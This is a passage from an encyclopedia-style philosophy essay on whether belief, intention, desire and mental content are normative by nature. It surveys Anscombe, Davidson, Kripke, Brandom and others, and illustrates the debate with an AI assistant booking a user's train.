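# Whether belief, intention and desire are normative by nature

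## Attitudes, contents and norms

Beliefs, intentions and desires are mental states that are about something, and people explain one another's behaviour by citing them. Philosophers disagree over whether such states are also, by their nature, subject to norms, which are standards for how things ought to be or what someone ought to do. Normativists think that part of what it is to believe something is that the belief ought to be true, and that part of what it is to intend something is that the intention ought to fit with one's other plans. Anti-normativists think that a belief or an intention is a psychological fact like any other. They hold that it could be described completely without the word "ought", and that the standards by which we judge it come from what we happen to care about. The modern debate began in the late 1950s. It spans the philosophy of mind, the philosophy of language and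 ethics, and now also bears on the design of AI systems that have to work out what their users want.

An example helps to keep the distinctions clear. A user asks an AI assistant to book her a train to a meeting. She believes the meeting is on Thursday, but it is on Wednesday. She intends to arrive before ten, and she prefers the cheapest fare.

The user's belief, intention and preference are attitudes, and each has a content, which is what the attitude is about. Rey (2007), in *Resisting normativism in psychology*, defines content as whatever serves as the object of verbs such as "think", "judge" and "prefer". Although Rey opposes normativism, this definition is neutral. People can have different attitudes to the same content. The user believes that the meeting is on Thursday, while a colleague with a dentist's appointment on Wednesday may merely hope that it is. The meeting is not on Thursday,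 but only the user has made a mistake. In a starker example from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Aim of Belief*, there is nothing wrong with imagining that snow is black, but there is something wrong with believing it. So if there is a norm here, it seems to depend on the attitude of believing, and not only on the content being false.

Suppose a norm forbids believing what is false. Someone who believes something false breaks this norm, but her belief is still a belief, and the norm is still in force for her, meaning that it applies to her and others can fault her by it. Normativists claim that being subject to the norm is essential to belief, not that obeying it is. Their claim is therefore consistent with the fact that many beliefs are false, which people new to the subject often raise as an objection.

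### Three claims about norms

Hardly anyone denies that we can judge attitudes by norms, not even Papineau, who opposes normativism. In Papineau and Tanney (1999), *Normativity and Judgement*, he argues that norms of judgement derive from moral or personal values, especially the values people attach to truth. On that account, the user's belief is wrong because she will miss her meeting or because she cares about getting things right, and both reasons lie outside the belief. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to The Normativity of Meaning and Content* explain, using chairs as a comparison, that any way of sorting things has consequences for what people ought to do once somebody adds a suitable norm. If the caretaker allows only chairs in the hall, people ought not to bring in anything else, but nobody would conclude from this that chairs are normative by nature.

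The philosopher Ralph Wedgwood defends a much stronger claim, that being subject to norms is part of what an attitude is. According to the summary of his book *The Nature of Normativity* on the National Humanities Center's page, no one can explain the nature of beliefs, desires or decisions without stating normative facts. If Wedgwood is right, a state of the user's mind that no such standard applied to would not be a belief about her meeting, even if it affected her behaviour just as a belief would.

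Some normativists also claim that norms determine which content an attitude has. On their view, norms are at least part of what makes the user's belief a belief about Thursday, rather than about Wednesday or nothing at all. This doesn't follow from the claim about the nature of attitudes. One could think that belief is by nature answerable to truth, but that ordinary causal links between a person and her surroundings determine what each of her beliefs is about. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *The Normativity of Meaning and Content* (2009) treats the step from belief to content as needing its own argument. It also records an opposing suggestion from Jeff Speaks that if belief is normative, that alone may explain why content looks normative too.

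A further question is whether an attitude's content explains the norms that govern it, or the norms explain the content. One might say that because the user's belief has the content that the meeting is on Thursday, she ought to hold it only if the meeting is on Thursday. This leaves open how the belief got its content. Or one might say that her state is about Thursday because of the norms that govern it. For example, anyone in that state ought to give it up on reading "Wednesday" in the invitation, and ought not to agree to be in another city on Thursday.

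Defenders of the latter view have more to prove. Finding a distinctive set of norms for every content is not enough, because one could just as well derive the norms from the contents. As the notes in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy point out, the state must have its content *because of* the norms, and that relation holds in only one direction. The view also needs a principle that leads from a given set of norms to exactly one content. Without one, the same norms could go with any content.

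### What the comparison with chess shows

When normativists explain how a norm could be part of what something is, they nearly always turn to games. They rely on a distinction, best known from John Searle, between rules that regulate something people would do anyway and rules that make an activity possible. Table manners regulate eating, for example, while the rules of chess make it possible to play chess. García-Carpintero's *How to Understand Rule-Constituted Kinds* examines Searle's version in detail. Searle thought that rules of the second kind typically have the form "doing X counts as doing Y in context C". This is too narrow, because ice hockey's rule against spearing an opponent with the stick is a plain prohibition but is still part of what makes the game ice hockey. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy therefore uses a different definition, on which norms are constitutive of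 an activity if nobody can engage in it unless those norms are in force.

Hanson (2024), in *How and When to be a Constitutivist*, distinguishes two kinds of constitutive norm in chess. A person must follow some norms to count as playing chess at all. She must follow others to play it well, such as the norm against missing a chance to checkmate, and if she breaks one of these she is still playing chess, but badly. Both kinds are constitutive because they apply to anyone who is playing and to nobody who isn't, so a passer-by who ignores the same chance to checkmate has done nothing wrong.

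Even the rules for moving the pieces in chess are more lenient than philosophers' examples tend to suggest. Under the Laws of Chess of the international federation, FIDE (2022), an illegal move does not end the game. The players return to the position before it and carry on, and the opponent gets two extra minutes. A second illegal move by the same player normally loses the game, which implies that the player was still playing it. García-Carpintero emphasizes provisions like these, as well as cases of cheating. The pitcher Gaylord Perry is generally thought to have thrown illegal spitballs throughout his career, and he is in the baseball Hall of Fame; it would be odd to say that neither he nor his teammates ever played baseball in those games. García-Carpintero therefore sides with Timothy Williamson, who holds that breaking a constitutive rule does not take you out of the game. On this account,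 the definition of castling prohibits the move while in check but does not make it impossible. There must be some limit, since a person who pushes the pieces about at random isn't playing chess, but an occasional breach is well within it.

This is the only version of the comparison that could work for belief. If a belief had to be true to be a belief, the user, who is wrong about the day of her meeting, would have no belief about it, and we could not explain why she asked for a ticket on Thursday.

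Hanson also argues that the norms of belief behave like those of a game. One can comply with a constitutive norm, transgress it, or sidestep it by leaving the activity. If a chess player ought to move her queen but takes a phone call and never comes back, she has broken no norm of chess, even though she hasn't moved the queen. A norm against moving her knight is different, because walking out is not a way of moving the knight. So one can fail to do what a norm requires without being at fault, but doing what a norm forbids is always a fault. Hanson finds the same asymmetry in belief, using a case from Adam Leite. Someone at a convention centre notices that everybody coming through a door has a dog with them. She has excellent evidence that the next person will have one too, but she doesn't care and forms no belief about it. This is not a failing, whereas believing a contradiction is a failing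 however little one cares about the subject. Hanson argues that the best explanation is that the norms of belief are constitutive norms of some activity, such as inquiring or forming and maintaining beliefs.

The argument is good within its limits, but it applies the norms to an activity, and a belief is a state. The user still believed she had a meeting on Thursday while she was asleep. We can get from norms of inquiry to the nature of belief only if keeping that belief overnight counts as part of the activity, and it is not obvious that she was doing anything.

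### Concepts, properties and the word "ought"

"Belief is normative" can be a claim about the concept of belief or about belief itself. In *Normative Concepts*, Eklund illustrates the difference between a concept and what it stands for with a story about Martians. They notice that humans use the word "right", and they introduce their own word, "thgir", for whatever property "right" stands for. Their interest is purely clinical, and they don't use the word to recommend or condemn anything. The two words stand for the same property, but only "right" expresses a normative concept. Similarly, a person can have the concept of water without knowing that water is H2O.

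Some philosophers, such as Allan Gibbard on linguistic meaning, accept normativism about a concept but not about the property it refers to. Hill (2013), in the review *Meaning and Normativity*, explains that Gibbard defends a weak thesis, that claims about meaning imply claims about what one ought to accept, and a strong one, that any acceptable definition of meaning must contain an "ought". Both theses concern the concept of meaning. Gibbard takes the property of meaning to be natural, so the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy does not count his position as normativism about meaning. By the same standard, someone who thinks that we can't *understand* what a belief is without thinking of it as answerable to truth has not yet made a claim about what beliefs are.

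Prescriptive norms concern what someone ought to do: the user ought to check the invitation. Evaluative norms concern what would be good: it would be better if her belief were true, whether or not anyone is responsible for making it true. Most normativists have prescriptions in mind, and they need prescriptions that do not depend on the person's goals. Georg Henrik von Wright's example "If you want to make the hut habitable, you ought to heat it" does not apply to someone who is content with a cold hut. Papineau could readily accept a norm of this kind on the user's belief (if she wants to be at the meeting, she ought to get the day right).

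The chess comparison can mislead. Eklund classes the "should" of chess as merely formal, like that of etiquette, and contrasts it with the authoritative "should" of morality or of what one ought to do all things considered. A father who lets his daughter win at chess plays badly by the standards of the game but may be doing what he ought to do. So proving that truth is a constitutive norm of belief would not settle how much weight that norm carries.

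Then there is the place of "ought" in a conditional sentence. Write O for "you ought to see to it that":

Narrow scope: if C, then O(X)

Wide scope: O(if C, then X)

Suppose the user intends to attend the meeting and mistakenly believes that she must travel on Thursday to do so. The narrow reading implies that she ought to intend to travel on Thursday, which would make her miss the meeting. The wide reading implies only that she ought not to have the intention and the belief without also intending to travel on Thursday. She can comply by planning to travel then, by giving up on the meeting, or, best of all, by giving up the belief, which the invitation contradicts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's supplement *Problems for Wide-Scoping* has a more troubling example, in which someone intends to stay in power and believes that this requires killing a rival. Only the narrow reading implies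 that this person ought to intend the murder.

The wide reading has a difficulty of its own. If the would-be murderer cannot change either the intention or the belief, the only way to comply is to intend to kill. Ability matters because many philosophers accept that "ought" implies "can", meaning that if someone ought to do something, she is able to do it. This principle is a problem for prescriptive norms on belief in particular, because people do not seem able to believe things at will. The user could not believe that the meeting is on Wednesday just because somebody offered her money. The principle is also a problem for the simplest truth norm, on which one ought to believe something if and only if it is true, since nobody could believe every truth. Evaluative norms avoid these problems because they do not require anything of anyone.

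A companion principle holds that "ought" implies the possibility of violation. Forbidding what nobody could do is as pointless as demanding it, so a standard that every believer met automatically would not be a prescription. Both principles have critics.

Designers who aim at intent alignment want an AI system that tries to do what its user wants, so they need to know what kind of fact a want is. If wants are purely psychological facts, the system can in principle find out what the user wants before making any judgement about what she ought to want. If what she wants depends partly on norms, the system needs a view of how her attitudes ought to fit together before it can tell whether she is asking for a seat on Thursday or for a way to get to her meeting.

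## Mistakes and assumed rationality, 1957 to 1974

In her book *Intention* (1957), the British philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe describes a man going round town with a shopping list while a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. The two lists may match word for word. If the shopper's list has "butter" on it and he buys margarine, the mistake is in what he did, and he can't correct it by changing the word on his list. If the detective writes "butter" when the man bought margarine, the mistake is in the detective's list, and he can correct it by changing the word. A shopping list the man wrote himself expresses an intention, and one his wife gave him expresses an order, but both relate to his purchases in the same way.

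Frost (2012), in *Mental Capacities and Their Imperfect Exercises*, quotes this passage and traces what later philosophers made of it. Anscombe thinks that some mistakes in action do not come from a false belief, as the shopper's might if he thought the tub in his hand contained butter. A man says to himself "Now I press Button A" and presses Button B. Frost adds a clearer case, in which someone reaches for the right button and stubs her thumb on the side of the machine. She believed nothing false, but she failed to do what she meant to.

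The detective's job is to record what the man buys, and that alone would explain why a wrong entry in his list is a mistake. So the list doesn't show that a false belief also breaks a norm. Frost therefore prefers to talk about mistaken beliefs, since people pick up false beliefs through idle observation, without doing any task badly. Normativists and their opponents disagree about whether such a belief violates a norm or is merely false, and Anscombe's story doesn't show which side is right.

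### Direction of fit

Other philosophers turned the story into a theory of mental states in general. John Searle, who made the term "direction of fit" popular, wrote that a belief has the responsibility of matching the world, whereas if a desire goes unfulfilled the fault is, so to speak, the world's. Mark Platts put the contrast in terms of what should change:

Belief: the mind ought to fit the world.

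Desire: the world ought to fit the mind.

If these were definitions, they would establish normativism about both belief and desire. But Platts qualified the claim that the world should change to fit our desires with the word "crudely". Someone may want to commit a murder out of curiosity, and there is no obvious sense in which the world ought to change to fit that desire.

Direction of fit need not involve norms. Michael Smith (1994) defined it by what attitudes tend to do. When a person seems to perceive that something is not so, a belief that it is so tends to disappear, while a desire that it be so tends to persist and disposes the person to bring it about. An anti-normativist could accept this definition. Frost objects that some beliefs and desires do not behave this way. My desire that the car outside be red at this moment fades once I see that it isn't, and my belief in a friend's innocence,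 after years of trust, may survive a good deal of evidence against her.

Lloyd Humberstone tried to ground the norm in the person's own intentions. On his theory, to believe something is partly to intend not to believe it if it is false, and to want something is partly to intend that it come about. But people have desires they disown and do not intend to satisfy. The theory is also circular, because intentions are among the states whose direction of fit it was supposed to explain.

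Frost's main objection is that belief and desire are not mirror images. If they were, the same kind of "ought" would apply to both, only in the opposite direction. A moral "ought" fails because of desires such as a murderous one. An "ought" based on survival fails because false beliefs sometimes help people survive. The best remaining candidate is a bare standard of correctness, but it doesn't apply equally to both sides. Every belief can be assessed for truth, but Anscombe describes a man who sets out to buy shark tackle in Oxford, where no shop sells it. He never begins to buy any, so there is no purchase to assess.

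It is also odd to address a norm to the world. Suppose I can no longer get into last year's jeans and complain that they ought to fit me. Frost calls this petulant, since jeans can do nothing to meet the demand. If "ought" implies "can", the norm must apply to someone who can comply with it, which on the practical side means the person acting.

Frost concludes that Anscombe never held a theory of direction of fit. She compared a belief with an *action*. A belief is correct if it is true, and an action is correct if the agent does what she had in mind to do. An unfulfilled desire to murder is not a mistake of any kind, although someone who has decided to murder may make a mistake in the attempt.

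These arguments count against using direction of fit to define belief and desire, but not against using it as a label for a rough contrast. They also don't refute the half of the view that concerns belief. Frost is a normativist who holds that a standard of correctness is part of what a belief is. But we can't get a norm for desire just by reversing the norm for belief.

### Davidson's interpreter

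An observer can learn the intentions of Anscombe's shopper from his shopping list. Without the list, the observer would just see a man putting things in a basket. The American philosopher Donald Davidson asked what would justify attributing any intentions or beliefs to such a man. He called the task of working out from scratch what someone believes, wants and means "radical interpretation". His argument, in papers published between 1970 and 1974, has three steps.

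Behaviour alone fits many combinations of belief and desire. Davidson thought that we explain an action by citing a belief and a desire together. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Davidson* gives the example of someone who flips a switch because he wants to turn on the light and believes that flipping the switch will do it. A woman who comes home after dark and flips the switch may have the same belief and desire. Or she may want the room to stay dark and believe that the light will come on by itself unless she flips the switch.

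The arithmetic is the same in both cases. Let *p* be how likely she thinks light is if she flips the switch, and *q* how likely she thinks it is if she doesn't. Let *L* and *D* be the values she places on light and on darkness. Flipping the switch is worth *pL* + (1 − *p*)*D* to her, and leaving it alone is worth *qL* + (1 − *q*)*D*. Subtracting the second from the first, we find that flipping is better by her lights whenever

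(*p* − *q*)(*L* − *D*) > 0.

This holds if both brackets are positive, as they are for a woman who wants light and believes the switch works, but also if both are negative. Later formal work on inferring preferences from behaviour generalizes the problem.

Watching her for longer may not rule out the second explanation. If the light comes on and she sits down with a book, we can keep that explanation by supposing that she thinks the room is still dark and likes holding books in the dark. If she does the same every evening, we can add that she never learns. We can always make such adjustments because, according to Davidson's *Mental Events* (1970), beliefs and desires lead to behaviour only in combination with further beliefs and desires, without limit.

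Asking someone what she believes doesn't avoid the problem either. Davidson imagines a man who answers "Yes" when asked whether there is life on Mars. The answer reveals his belief only if he understands English, meant to reply, took the sounds as a question, and so on. To interpret his words, we must already know something about his attitudes, such as which sentences he holds true.

Davidson's second step is the principle of charity. Interpreters have to look for a theory on which the person is "consistent, a believer of truths, and a lover of the good", as the interpreters understand these things. This favors the explanation on which the woman wants light and knows that the lamp is lit. She is facing the lamp with her eyes open, and she has picked up a book, so light is a sensible thing for her to want. On the rival explanation, she is wrong about the lamp every evening and has a taste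 for darkness that nothing else in her life supports. But Davidson expected that charity might leave several theories as acceptable compromises, with perhaps no objective grounds for choosing between them.

The third step is that charity is required, rather than just a useful working assumption, because an attitude gets its content from its place in a pattern of other attitudes. Yoo's *The Normativity of Intentionality* quotes a later example of Davidson's. If we are certain that someone believes Honolulu is west of Tahiti, and we take one of her remarks to show that she also believes Tahiti is west of Honolulu, we have probably misunderstood her. Beliefs are largely identified by how they relate to one another. People can make mistakes about Tahiti, but somebody who got everything about it wrong would no longer be thinking about Tahiti. So a large degree of rationality is a condition of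 having attitudes at all.

Davidson compares this with measuring length. If one rod is longer than a second and the second is longer than a third, the first must be longer than the third. Someone whose measurements seem to break this rule will suspect the measuring method, or suspect that the rods are changing shape. If the rule failed in general, we couldn't assign lengths to anything.

The argument is only a sketch. Patrick Suppes complained in *Davidson's Views on Psychology as a Science* that "Nothing is proved in detail", and Davidson said that nothing he had to offer on the irreducibility of the mental deserved to be called a proof. According to *The Relevance of Radical Interpretation*, he infers the role of rational norms from the constraints on a successful interpreter. This inference is the step most open to attack. If interpreters need charity only because they have only behaviour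 to go on, better evidence might make charity unnecessary, and rationality would not be part of what attitudes are.

David Lewis, replying to Davidson in 1974, gave his interpreter all the physical facts about a person, including facts about the brain. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, takes up the project for AI systems, where an interpreter can start from nearly complete knowledge of the computation. His goal is "thought logging", a running record of what a system believes and wants. In one study he discusses, researchers trained a neural network to play the board game Othello and then read off from its internal activity which squares held black tiles. They did not have to assume that the network was rational to find this correlation. Because correlations are easy to find, they also altered the activity to represent a white tile instead of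 a black one, and saw that the network's moves now suited the altered board. That check does look for moves that make sense given a supposed belief. So Lewis's objection may reduce the need for charity without removing it.

### From being rational to being subject to norms

If Davidson is right that nobody can have attitudes without being largely rational, are attitudes subject to norms? In 1974 he wrote of an "irreducibly normative element in all attributions of attitude", and many readers have taken him to be a normativist.

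For Davidson, to ascribe an attitude is to describe someone, not to approve or disapprove of the attitude. As Yoo explains, the statement that John believes the planets orbit the sun is true or false in the same way as a statement about the planets. She finds four ideas behind Davidson's phrase. The first is that attitudes are by nature open to rational assessment. The second is that interpreters use standards of rationality, including when they advise and criticize people. The third is that logical relations help determine which attitude is which. The fourth is that interpreters must find in other minds the standards they follow themselves, whereas astronomers need not find their own standards in black holes.

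Yoo thinks the four ideas support one another and together explain the normative element. But most of them concern what interpreters do or how attitudes are related, and it doesn't follow that the person being interpreted *ought* to do anything. Yoo grants that clocks and livers are also open to assessment.

A constitutive norm has to be in force but need not be obeyed. Davidson's condition requires people's attitudes to mostly conform to a pattern, but it does not require any norm to be in force. His own comparison with length illustrates the difference. Rods must conform to the rule about "longer than" to have lengths, but they are under no obligation to conform.

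Timothy Schroeder argues in *Donald Davidson's Theory of Mind is Non-Normative* that the usual reading of Davidson rests on a confusion. He separates a norm's scheme for sorting things from its "force-maker", which is whatever gives the norm its force. A speed limit, for example, sorts cars into those going over fifty and those going slower, and the law makes it binding on drivers. An engineer studying tyre wear can sort cars the same way without caring about the law. On Schroeder's reading, Davidson is like the engineer, because he uses the distinction between rational and irrational patterns to say which creatures have minds and prescribes nothing. Schroeder also sketches how one might build a further, truly normative theory on Davidson's foundations.

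Kathrin Glüer and Åsa Wikforss go further, holding that accounts of what constitutes meaning or mental states are at odds with normative accounts, as García-Carpintero reports in *Constitutive vs. Normative Accounts of Speech and Mental Acts*. An example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy shows why one might think so. If someone regularly uses "arcane" where other people would say "ancient", one can hold that she has broken no obligation and that "arcane" means *ancient* when she says it. Similarly, someone whose states are not connected as beliefs about Tahiti would have to be has done nothing wrong, but has no beliefs about Tahiti. And if "ought" implies the possibility of violation, "be largely rational" can't be a prescription for thinkers, because no thinker could violate it.

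A normativist can reply that Davidson said "largely". Nobody can be completely irrational, but people can and do violate particular requirements, for example by holding contradictory beliefs. This reply is correct, so the appeal to violation rules out only the blanket demand. But the reply doesn't show that the particular requirements are norms, because any pattern that mostly holds has exceptions, whether or not anybody is at fault for them. Davidson's argument is therefore compatible with normativism but doesn't establish it. Philosophers who later made rational requirements part of the essence of attitudes had to add the claim that people ought to meet them.

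### Coherence or responsiveness to reasons

It also matters what "rational" means here. In *Minimal Rationality*, Müller examines the principle, from Ronald de Sousa's *The Rationality of Emotion* (1987), that a state is an attitude only if it is rational under some true description. Even a foolish desire meets this weak requirement if, taken by itself, it presents its object as good, though it looks irrational next to the person's other desires.

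On one interpretation, minimal rationality is coherence. Its requirements are mostly wide-scope and rule out combinations of attitudes. For example, it is incoherent to believe that it is raining and that if it is raining the match is off, without believing that the match is off. On the other, minimal rationality is responsiveness to reasons. De Sousa assigns each kind of attitude a "formal object", the feature that makes it correct: truth for belief, goodness for desire, danger for fear. We can understand a man's fear of an approaching dog because its aggressive manner gives him a reason to be afraid. Müller argues that de Sousa officially favours coherence, but that his account of formal objects fits responsiveness to reasons better.

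Müller counts Davidson among those who understand rationality as coherence. But coherence alone doesn't settle the case of the light switch. If the woman wants darkness and believes that the room is dark and that the switch prevents light, her attitudes are coherent. We reject that interpretation because she would have to be ignoring the lamp in front of her. So Davidson's charity, which also asks for true beliefs and sensible desires, already involves something like responsiveness to reasons.

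Normativists have some cause to welcome this. It is hard to explain why anyone ought to be coherent for its own sake, since a would-be murderer can become more coherent by forming the intention to kill. A reason, by contrast, counts in favour of an attitude, so if attitudes must respond to reasons, the account of what they are includes a normative notion. Müller accordingly argues that whether minimal rationality can support normativism depends significantly on how we interpret it, and he cites Benjamin Kiesewetter and Errol Lord, who think that coherence supports normativism less well. Still, Schroeder's distinction applies again. An anti-normativist can say that the woman's eyes and brain bring her beliefs into line with the lamps around her, and that we can describe this process fully without adding that it ought to happen.

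### Shaping minds to shared norms

Davidson's interpreter tries to find out what somebody already thinks. McGeer (2015), in *Mind-making practices*, argues instead that the main point of ascribing attitudes such as belief and desire is to help one another form minds that fit shared norms. She calls this "mind-making", and her position the regulative view.

McGeer takes learning chess as her model. Beginners learn the rules, but they also need practice and much correction before they can think as chess players do. They can then see what other players are trying to do, because everyone has trained in the same way. If an opponent makes a baffling move, a player concludes that one of them has gone wrong and needs correcting, rather than looking for other rules that the move might fit. In McGeer's view, we deal with baffling beliefs in the same way. We hold each other to norms about what to believe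 on the evidence we have, what it is appropriate to desire, and what to do given our beliefs and desires.

This supplies what Davidson's argument lacked. People who correct one another and accept correction do more than conform to a pattern, because they treat the norms as in force. If the woman with the light switch had sincerely told a friend that the room was dark, the friend would have pointed at the lamp to correct her, not just noted an unusual belief.

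An obvious objection is that we also explain what animals do by citing their attitudes. McGeer's own example is a squirrel that runs up a tree because it fears a barking dog. The explanation works even though nobody has taught the squirrel any norms. She replies that any creature that behaves flexibly and manages to survive will conform, within its limits, to the core norms of rationality. Her reply explains why we can predict squirrels, but it appeals only to conformity. If conforming is enough for the squirrel to have its fear, then being answerable to shared norms is not part of what fear is, though it may well be part of what makes human minds as they are. A defender of normativism about attitudes in general would have to deny that the squirrel is literally afraid of the dog, or find a norm that applies to the squirrel even though nobody corrects it.

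## Rules as the source of content, from 1982

Davidson's interpreter works out what a person thinks by asking which thoughts would make most sense of her. In *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982), Saul Kripke asked whether any fact about a person settles what she means, even by a word as simple as "plus". He drew this puzzle from Ludwig Wittgenstein's later work. It concerns language but seems to apply to thoughts as well, and some philosophers came to hold that thoughts have their content because of rules.

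### Plus and quus

Suppose I have never added numbers as large as 57. Someone asks me for 68 plus 57, and I answer 125. A sceptic then suggests that, if I want to go on using "plus" as I did in the past, I should answer 5. Perhaps what I meant by "plus" was never addition but another function, "quus":

*x* quus *y* = *x* + *y*, if *x* and *y* are both less than 57

*x* quus *y* = 5, otherwise.

Every sum I have ever done fits both functions, so my past answers don't show which one I meant. It doesn't help to say that I had a method, such as counting out two heaps of marbles, combining them and counting the result. I have never done this with a heap of 57 or more, so the sceptic can ask what I meant by "count". The sceptic accepts that 68 + 57 = 125, but asks what it is about me that makes 125, and not 5, the answer that fits what I meant.

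Kripke has several objections to the view that my dispositions fix what I mean by "plus". The view appeals to the fact that, even before anyone asked me what 68 plus 57 is, I would have said 125 if asked. But some numbers are so long that I would die before I had taken them in, so I have no dispositions to add them. People are also disposed to make mistakes. A woman who always forgets to carry will say that 68 plus 57 is 115. If her dispositions fixed what she meant, she would mean some function for which 115 is the right answer, and she would never get a sum wrong.

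Kripke's further objection started the debate about norms. He argued that whatever fixes what I mean must settle what I *ought* to answer (the normative premise), but my dispositions settle only what I *will* answer. He wrote that the relation between meaning and future action is "normative, not descriptive".

This premise is easily confused with the point about mistakes, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats separately. Someone might propose that the woman means whichever function she would settle on after checking her work carefully. If so, 115 is a mistake, and the theory allows for error without implying that she ought to do anything. The sceptic can still ask why those dispositions should count as meaning addition rather than some function that differs from it for larger numbers. Answering that requires a principle linking dispositions to meanings, but a theory that appealed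 to norms would need such a principle too.

The normative premise is disputed. Suppose a burglar asks me for 68 plus 57 because the answer opens my neighbour's safe. I mean addition by "plus", but I ought to say something false. A normativist can reply that I have an obligation to answer 125, but that a more important one outweighs it. Anandi Hattiangadi objects that genuine obligations don't lapse because people don't care about them. If neither I nor my listener cares whether I get the sum right, it is hard to see what obligation I have. Daniel Whiting, who defends the premise, thinks a wrong answer would still violate an obligation, though not a serious one. The example doesn't settle the dispute, because both sides agree that 125 is the true answer and disagree only over whether this implies anything about what I ought to say.

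### From words to concepts

A word could have meant something else, so a speaker can go wrong with it in two ways. If I mistake a red car for a green one and call it "green", I have chosen the right word for a false belief. If I believe the car is green but say "red" by a slip of the tongue, I say something true but have chosen the wrong word for my belief.

When I think that the car is green, I don't pick out a mental sign, so I can't pick the wrong one. Someone might conclude that the total is 5 whenever one of the numbers is 57 or more, see nothing odd in this, and plan her purchases accordingly. It is more plausible that she is using the concept of quus correctly than that she is misusing the concept of addition. So the normative premise can't require people to use the concept of addition *as* the concept of addition, because nobody could use it in any other way.

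Tyler Burge's work suggests a way to resist this. In his best-known example, a man believes he has arthritis in his thigh. When his doctor tells him that arthritis affects only the joints, he accepts the correction. Burge concludes that the man misapplied the concept of arthritis but had it all along, because he was relying on his community's use of the word. But as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, this conclusion depends on the man's willingness to defer to others. Someone who deferred to nobody would still have concepts, and the experts have nobody to defer to. So a norm that comes from deference isn't essential to having thoughts with content.

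People can still make mistakes in judging and reasoning, such as judging that a red car is green or adding 68 and 57 in their heads and getting 115. Normativists about content have therefore looked for norms on the attitudes in which people use concepts, especially belief. Paul Boghossian, for example, argues that content is normative because belief is subject to a norm of truth. Opponents reply that even if there are rules for applying a concept in judgement, people aren't subject to them merely because they have the concept. In *Rules of Belief and the Normativity of Intentional Content*, Green calls this the "Source Objection" and argues that it fails.

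### Brandom's commitments and entitlements

The normative premise is that norms follow from meaning, which leaves open whether meaning depends on norms. But if dispositions can't determine what I ought to answer, it is natural to suspect that content is fixed by what people ought to do. Robert Brandom developed this idea at length in *Making It Explicit* (1994).

For Brandom, to judge something is to take on a commitment that others can hold one to. If I judge that a crate contains 68 red marbles, 57 blue ones and nothing else, I am committed to its containing 125 marbles, and to its containing more than 100. I am *entitled* to my judgement if I have counted the marbles, but not if I have guessed. Commitments can also exclude entitlements, so if I am committed to there being 125 marbles, I am not entitled to claim that there are only 5. People keep track of one another's commitments and entitlements,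 rather as players keep score in a game. The content of a judgement is its place in this system: what it commits one to, what would entitle one to it, and what it rules out.

This distinguishes plus from quus, since someone who thinks that the number of marbles is 68 *quus* 57 is committed to there being 5. Rules of pure logic would not be enough, because a rule such as "from P, and if P then Q, infer Q" applies to judgements about any subject. Brandom therefore includes inferences that depend on the subject matter, such as the one from "this is red all over" to "this is not green".

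Brandom locates these norms in social practices, in which people treat one another's performances as correct or incorrect. He thinks the norms cannot all be explicit rules, because people would need further rules for applying those rules. He also thinks they cannot be mere regularities in behaviour, because any finite stretch of behaviour fits many regularities, as the sceptic's example shows, and a regularity by itself doesn't make departures from it mistakes.

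Brandom imagines a community whose members may enter a certain hut only if they are carrying a leaf from a particular tree. If they beat offenders with sticks, we can describe the punishment without mentioning norms. But they might instead take away offenders' right to attend the weekly festival. That punishment changes what someone may do, so explaining it requires another norm. Treating something as correct can also be correct or incorrect, and Brandom concludes that it is "norms all the way down".

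Critics doubt that this explains enough. If being correct is a matter of being correctly taken to be correct, the account explains how some norms depend on others, but not how a community without norms could acquire them. Hattiangadi (2003) argues in *Making it Implicit* that appealing to practices does not let Brandom avoid the choice between explicit rules and regularities, as he himself understands it. Objectivity is also a problem, since a crate may contain 124 marbles even if everyone takes 125 to be correct. Brandom wants to allow for this, but it is not clear how he can if norms depend on what people treat as correct.

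The circle would be less worrying if Brandom were trying to clarify what people are doing when they talk about norms, rather than to reduce norms to something else. But then he would not have explained what fixes content in a world that at first contained no norms. The squirrel that runs from a dog is also a problem for his account, because it keeps no score of anybody's commitments. Brandom grants such animals beliefs and desires only in a derivative sense.

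### The dilemma of regress and idleness

In 2009 Kathrin Glüer and Åsa Wikforss argued that any view on which rules fix content faces a dilemma. Swindlehurst's *Blind Rule-Following and the Regress of Motivations* sets out the part of their argument about following rules. This part relies on the difference between following a rule and merely conforming to it. When I walk down a corridor, I put one foot in front of the other, but I am not following a rule to do so. Glüer and Wikforss hold that to follow a rule I must accept it, and my accepting it must help explain why I act as I do, though I need not be conscious of any of this.

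Now suppose that nobody can have a belief with content without following rules. I come to believe that the crate contains 125 marbles by following a rule, R. My motivation would have to be something like this:

1. I want to believe what R requires me to believe.
2. I believe that R requires me to believe that the crate contains 125 marbles.
3. So I want to believe that the crate contains 125 marbles.

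The further belief in the second line also has content, so I must have followed a rule in forming it. For that I need to believe that R requires me to believe that R requires me to believe that the crate contains 125 marbles. This belief needs another, and so on without end. Each belief must come before the one it helps to explain, so I could never have a first belief. The desire in the first line also has content, which a theory of content has to explain.

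A normativist can avoid the regress by denying that thinkers have to follow the rules. But then we need to know how forming beliefs under a rule differs from walking down the corridor. If there is no difference, we can explain people's beliefs just as well without the rule. W. V. Quine gave a similar warning about rules of language in 1935. He thought that if speakers never deliberately adopt a rule, calling their behaviour rule-governed risks being no more than "an idle label".

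Swindlehurst argues that the regress never begins. Wittgenstein compares following a rule to following a signpost. I have been trained, as part of an established custom, to react to signposts in a certain way, and I don't need a second rule to tell me how to use the first. When Wittgenstein says that he follows a rule "blindly", Swindlehurst takes him to mean that he doesn't *interpret* it, not that he doesn't accept it. Similarly, my training can lead me directly to the belief in the second line, without a further rule.

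This may explain how people who already have thoughts can follow rules without endless reasoning. It defends the view that norms guide belief, which is Swindlehurst's topic, but it is much less help to someone who thinks that rules fix all content. On this account, accepting a rule R is a state whose content includes R. If rules fix the content of every state, we still need to know how they fix the content of this one.

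### Norms that do not guide anyone

Jarvis (2012), in *Norms of Intentionality*, rejects the assumption that norms on content must guide thinkers. In his view, these norms apply to mental states themselves, as other norms apply to tools. A broken mousetrap and a plastic spoon are equally bad at catching mice, but only the mousetrap is failing to do what it ought to.

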